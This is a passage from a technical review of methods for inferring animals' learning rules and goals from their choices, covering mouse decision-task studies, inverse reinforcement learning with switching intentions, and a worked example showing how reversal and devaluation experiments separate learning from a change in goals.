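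The tests also showed several weaknesses. When the observer's value for the starting sensitivity was too high by 2, the typical error in the recovered changes rose from 0.013 to 0.152. When the observer had the wrong formula for choices, the error rose by 62%. If half the animals learned quickly and half slowly, the network recovered an intermediate rule that described neither group. Animals that began below chance were the most informative. The error was 0.013 for animals with a starting sensitivity of −2, which initially favored the wrong side, and 0.029 for animals that started at 2 and had little left to learn.

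Liu and colleagues then trained the networks on some of the IBL mice and used them to predict the choices of others. They used 12 mice and up to 10,000 trials from each. The last column of the table converts the models' scores into the typical probability that a model assigned to a mouse's actual choice, assuming a total of 120,000 trials.

| Model | Log-likelihood on held-out mice | Typical probability of the actual choice |
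|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, baseline cannot be negative | −68,532 | 56.5% |
| REINFORCE | −60,576 | 60.4% |
| Network that predicts choices directly | −60,564 | 60.4% |
| Network rule without memory | −60,360 | 60.5% |
| Network rule with memory | −59,892 | 60.7% |

The networks' advantage over REINFORCE is statistically significant but small, so the formula was already a good summary of how these mice learn. Allowing the baseline to be negative made a much bigger difference. The networks have no built-in baseline, but they learned the same pattern, in which a mouse's sensitivity changed after an error in the direction that lowers accuracy.

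The network with a memory also inferred larger changes after a run of rewarded trials than after a run of unrewarded ones. The effect faded with time but was still detectable for trials 27 to 30 steps back. It did not appear consistently when Liu and colleagues simulated a mixture of fast and slow learners, which might have produced the pattern artificially because fast learners earn more rewards.

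They call recovering flexible rules from two-way choices an "under-constrained inverse problem", in which different networks can fit almost equally well. They therefore repeated each fit from three random starting points. The fits predicted choices about equally well and differed modestly in the rules they recovered. All of them showed the harmful changes after errors, the difference between left and right, and the dependence on past trials, so these features are unlikely to be accidents of training. But all the fits used the same mice, network design and formula for choices, so they would share any error that came from one of these.

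### Inferring the objective of a single mouse

A rule fitted to a whole group may hide differences between animals. Liebana et al. (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, found that 30 mice took diverse but systematic routes from novice to expert. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* reports large individual differences among more than 100 mice, though most passed through three stages of understanding the task.

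In *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, Geadah and Pillow (2025) fit a separate rule to each of 31 IBL mice, which trained for a median of 22 days and 12,708 trials. In a conference abstract on the same approach, *Inferring single-animal learning objectives in mice decision-making* (2025), they describe their aim as inferring the objective that drives a mouse's learning. Like Ramponi and colleagues, they assume that each change during learning follows the slope of that objective. This comes close to the joint problem, because the objective describes what the mouse is learning to achieve.

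Their model has five inputs: a constant, the contrast on the left, the contrast on the right, the previous choice and the previous correct side. Each input has its own weight, learning rate and baseline, and each weight can decay toward zero, which represents forgetting. Geadah and Pillow found that this model fit better than one that shared its parameters across inputs. Mice learned one side faster than the other, with no overall preference for left or right. The baselines were again negative. According to the abstract, forgetting terms improved the description of learning, but in the full paper, removing the decay made no significant difference once the model had baselines.

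In a check that did not depend on the model, Geadah and Pillow found that accuracy was considerably lower after an error than in shuffled trials. This is weaker evidence than it seems if the shuffling mixes trials from all of training. Suppose a mouse is right 50% of the time in the first half of training and 80% in the second, and errors have no effect on it. Its overall accuracy is 65%, but its accuracy after an error is 59%, because most of its errors come from the first half.

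A negative baseline can also have more than one explanation. It makes a mouse more likely to repeat a choice even if the choice earned nothing, as a habit would. Liu and colleagues list habit, forgetting and a mistaken model as possible causes. Geadah and Pillow still find negative baselines with a model that includes the previous choice and so can account for a tendency to repeat the last turn. But a habit that builds up over many trials could still contribute to those baselines.

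Alternatively, the baseline could describe what the mouse wants. A mouse with a baseline of −0.5 changes its weights in the same way as a mouse that has no baseline but values water at 1.5 and an error at 0.5. The second mouse prefers water but also finds errors rewarding. The two descriptions are equivalent only if every weight has the same baseline, because a single pair of values for water and errors would affect all the weights alike. Geadah and Pillow's comparison does not show whether the baselines differ between weights, because the model with shared parameters also forced the learning rates to be equal.

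The model thus fixes most of the objective in advance, so Geadah and Pillow infer the experimenter's objective with corrections for each mouse, rather than an unconstrained goal. The model assumes that a correct choice has a positive reward and an error has none, that learning rates are positive, and that the mouse follows the slope of expected reward apart from the adjustments above. It has no term for the effort of turning the wheel, so if a mouse also cares about that, the effect will appear in the inferred bias, learning rate or baseline.

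They also compared this approach with temporal-difference learning, in which the mouse estimates the value of each choice. The two models can produce the same choice probabilities at any one moment, so they can be distinguished only by how those probabilities change over time. The gradient model fit the mice's choices better.

### Learning rates that change, in mice and people

Geadah and Pillow next let each mouse's overall learning rate drift from trial to trial. In the usual IBL training, which introduces faint patterns gradually, the average rate fluctuated and then rose, following accuracy (correlation 0.92). In other mice, which saw all contrasts from the start, the rate fell as accuracy improved (correlation −0.52). This fits the theory that animals should learn faster when their task keeps changing.

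But Geadah and Pillow point out that the learning rate and the reward are exchangeable in this model, so a mouse that seems to learn faster may instead have come to value the water more. If both groups were equally thirsty, their opposite trends make a simple change in thirst a less likely explanation, but how much each mouse cared about the task could still have changed.

People also adjust how they learn. *Human Strategy Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning Resembles Policy Gradient Ascent* tracks people's learning rates and choice noise in four bandit tasks. Models that let these parameters change over time predicted choices better than models that kept them fixed. The parameters tended to move in directions that raise the expected reward, and they changed more slowly than the choices did.

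Such a model takes its rewards from the task, so someone who becomes more interested in the payoffs will appear to choose less noisily. Xie's study of students comes closer to the joint problem because it estimated the subjective value of money together with the learning rule.

### Explaining the same changes by new goals

The methods so far in this section attribute changes in behavior to learning. Other methods assume that the animal already acts well for its current goal and attribute the changes to new goals. This is often reasonable, because animals get tired, quench their thirst and become curious. But *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a reward function that changes over time makes inference even more ambiguous, because the reward can then be ambiguous at every step. To reduce this ambiguity, it assumes that the reward changes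 as few times as possible, or that the rewards at different times share a small set of features.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that the animal switches at random, with fixed probabilities, between a small number of reward functions, or intentions. At each step, it is Boltzmann-rational for its current intention. Their algorithm, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, alternates between estimating which intention was active at each step and finding the reward function that best explains the steps assigned to each intention.

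They applied the algorithm to mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 positions, one of which had water. For ten thirsty mice, it found one intention that led straight to the water and another that led back to the entrance. For ten mice with free access to water, it found no water-seeking intention, only one for wandering through the labyrinth and one for returning to the entrance. The algorithm's input did not include which mice were thirsty, so this result is good evidence that it can detect a real difference in goals.

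Zhu and colleagues also conclude that intentions change abruptly, because their method predicted behavior better than an earlier one in which rewards change smoothly. But in a simulated grid, their method predicted better even when both methods used only one intention, so part of its advantage comes from how it finds rewards rather than from assuming abrupt changes.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue instead that natural behavior is a changing mixture of reusable components. Their method first learns features, or motifs, that describe where each action leads. It then finds the weights on these motifs that best explain the animal's choices, which gives the Q-values. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from these gives the reward. In a simulated 3 × 3 grid with nine tasks, the recovered rewards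 correlated at 0.96 with the true ones.

Wang and colleagues used another algorithm to divide the record of thirsty mice in the same labyrinth into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration, and treated that algorithm's rewards as the truth. The rewards from both methods had a correlation of only about 0.4 with an idealized map that rewards the water port, the home cage or every place equally. Agreement between the two methods is also weak evidence that the mice's goals changed, because both methods assume that they did.

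The number of goals depends on the method too. Zhu and colleagues settled on two for the thirsty mice, while *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) uses three. It gives the typical move a probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for an earlier method that also lets goals depend on history. It also notes that a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, which suggests another explanation for why a mouse leaves the port after drinking. The mouse may want water as much as before and simply have learned that no more will come for a while.

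The line between goals and learning rules becomes especially thin in Zhu and colleagues' last experiment. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the spouts switched roles whenever a mouse was doing well. The algorithm treated the last three choices and outcomes as the state, and found three intentions:

| Intention | Behavior | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
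| Exploitation | Stays after water, switches after none | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stays after water, chooses at random after none | 64% |
| Exploration | Tends to switch whatever happened | 56% |

The first of these is win-stay-lose-shift, which earlier sections treated as a learning rule. It becomes a goal here because the state includes past outcomes, so the reward function can give a value to "choosing left after left gave water". This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which rewards an agent for doing what it does. A simpler account is that the mice wanted water throughout and varied how they looked for it. Zhu and colleagues included a Q-learning model with forgetting as a baseline, but they emphasize the advantage of several intentions over one.

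Brain measurements offer a partial check on inferred goals. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards inferred from the free movements of mice correlated at about 0.3 with dopamine in the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. A correlation of that size accounts for about 9% of the variation. It also doesn't show that the inferred rewards represent a goal, because dopamine may carry other signals. Liebana et al. interpret dopamine as a teaching signal, and *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* connects it to what the animal believes its actions will lead to.

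### Two spouts and three mice

Learning and a new goal can produce the same record of choices. For example, three mice choose between a left spout that gives plain water and a right spout that gives sweet water. They all choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, and plain water is worth 0 to each of them.

- The spout learner values sweet water at 1. It keeps an estimate for each spout, starting at 0, and moves it halfway toward the value of each drink.
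- The contents learner also values sweet water at 1, but it learns what each spout contains. It initially expects plain water from both. Each sweet drink moves its belief that the right spout is sweet halfway toward certainty.
- The taste changer knows from the start what each spout contains. It is indifferent to sweet water at first, and each sweet drink moves its liking halfway toward 1.

All three mice choose the right spout 50% of the time at first, 73% after one sweet drink, 82% after two and 85% after three. Their probabilities match after every possible sequence of choices, so we can't tell the mice apart from any record of undisturbed behavior. Yet the first two are learning and have a fixed goal, while the taste changer has a new goal and has learned nothing about the spouts.

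The experimenter can intervene after the first sweet drink and observe the next choice. One option is to reverse the task by swapping the two drinks and making the swap obvious, for instance by smell. Another is to devalue the outcome by letting the mouse drink sweet water elsewhere until it no longer wants any, then testing it with both spouts dry so that it cannot learn anything new from them.

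| Chance of choosing the right spout | Spout learner | Contents learner | Taste changer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Drinks visibly swapped | 73% | 12% | 27% |
| Sweet water devalued | 73% | 50% | 50% |

Devaluation identifies the spout learner, whose estimates change only when it drinks from the spouts. If a mouse keeps choosing the right spout at the same rate after devaluation, a change of goal does not directly affect its choices and is therefore a poor explanation of its earlier behavior. But if the mouse stops preferring that spout, it could be either of the other two learners.

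Reversal distinguishes all three mice, because the contents learner learns everything it still had to learn from the swap, while the taste changer has developed only half of its eventual liking. The swap has to come early, because after three sweet drinks the last two mice would choose the right spout at similar rates, 12% and 15% of the time.

### What reversals and changes in thirst have shown

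In real reversal experiments, the reward usually stays the same while the correct response changes. If the animals still want the reward, their new behavior must come from learning or from switching to a rule they already know. In *The Periaqueductal Gray Selectively Supports Reversal Learning During a Flexible Discrimination Task*, mice learned which of two odors signaled a reward and passed 80% correct by the fourth day. After the odors switched roles, the mice reached the criterion again within two sessions on average, so they still had to learn, though not from scratch. A method that attributes changes in choices to changes in goals could infer that the mice lost interest in one odor and became interested in the other, even though they were working for the same reward throughout.

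An observer also cannot infer the cause of a change from its speed. *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task* studied monkeys that had to work out which rule applied in each block of trials. The monkeys switched between rules quickly but refined them slowly, and a model that relearned each rule from scratch could not reproduce this behavior. An observer who attributed every sudden change to a new goal would misinterpret it. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* found that new behavior in mice often appeared at the beginning of a session. A night's rest, a different level of thirst or a new understanding of the task could each cause this.

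Zhu and colleagues' comparison of thirsty and unrestricted mice comes closer to changing the goal alone. But the two groups differed in thirst from the start, so they also had different experiences in the labyrinth. A better test would let thirsty mice learn the route to the water, then give half of them as much as they wanted to drink, and compare the groups' first moves back in the labyrinth, before either group could learn anything new.

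Such tests need many animals because each animal makes only one first choice after an intervention. In the spout example, an observer who starts at even odds would need about four mice, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of contents learners over spout learners after a visible swap. Distinguishing contents learners from taste changers would take about 45 mice, even if every mouse had the same β and learned at the same speed.
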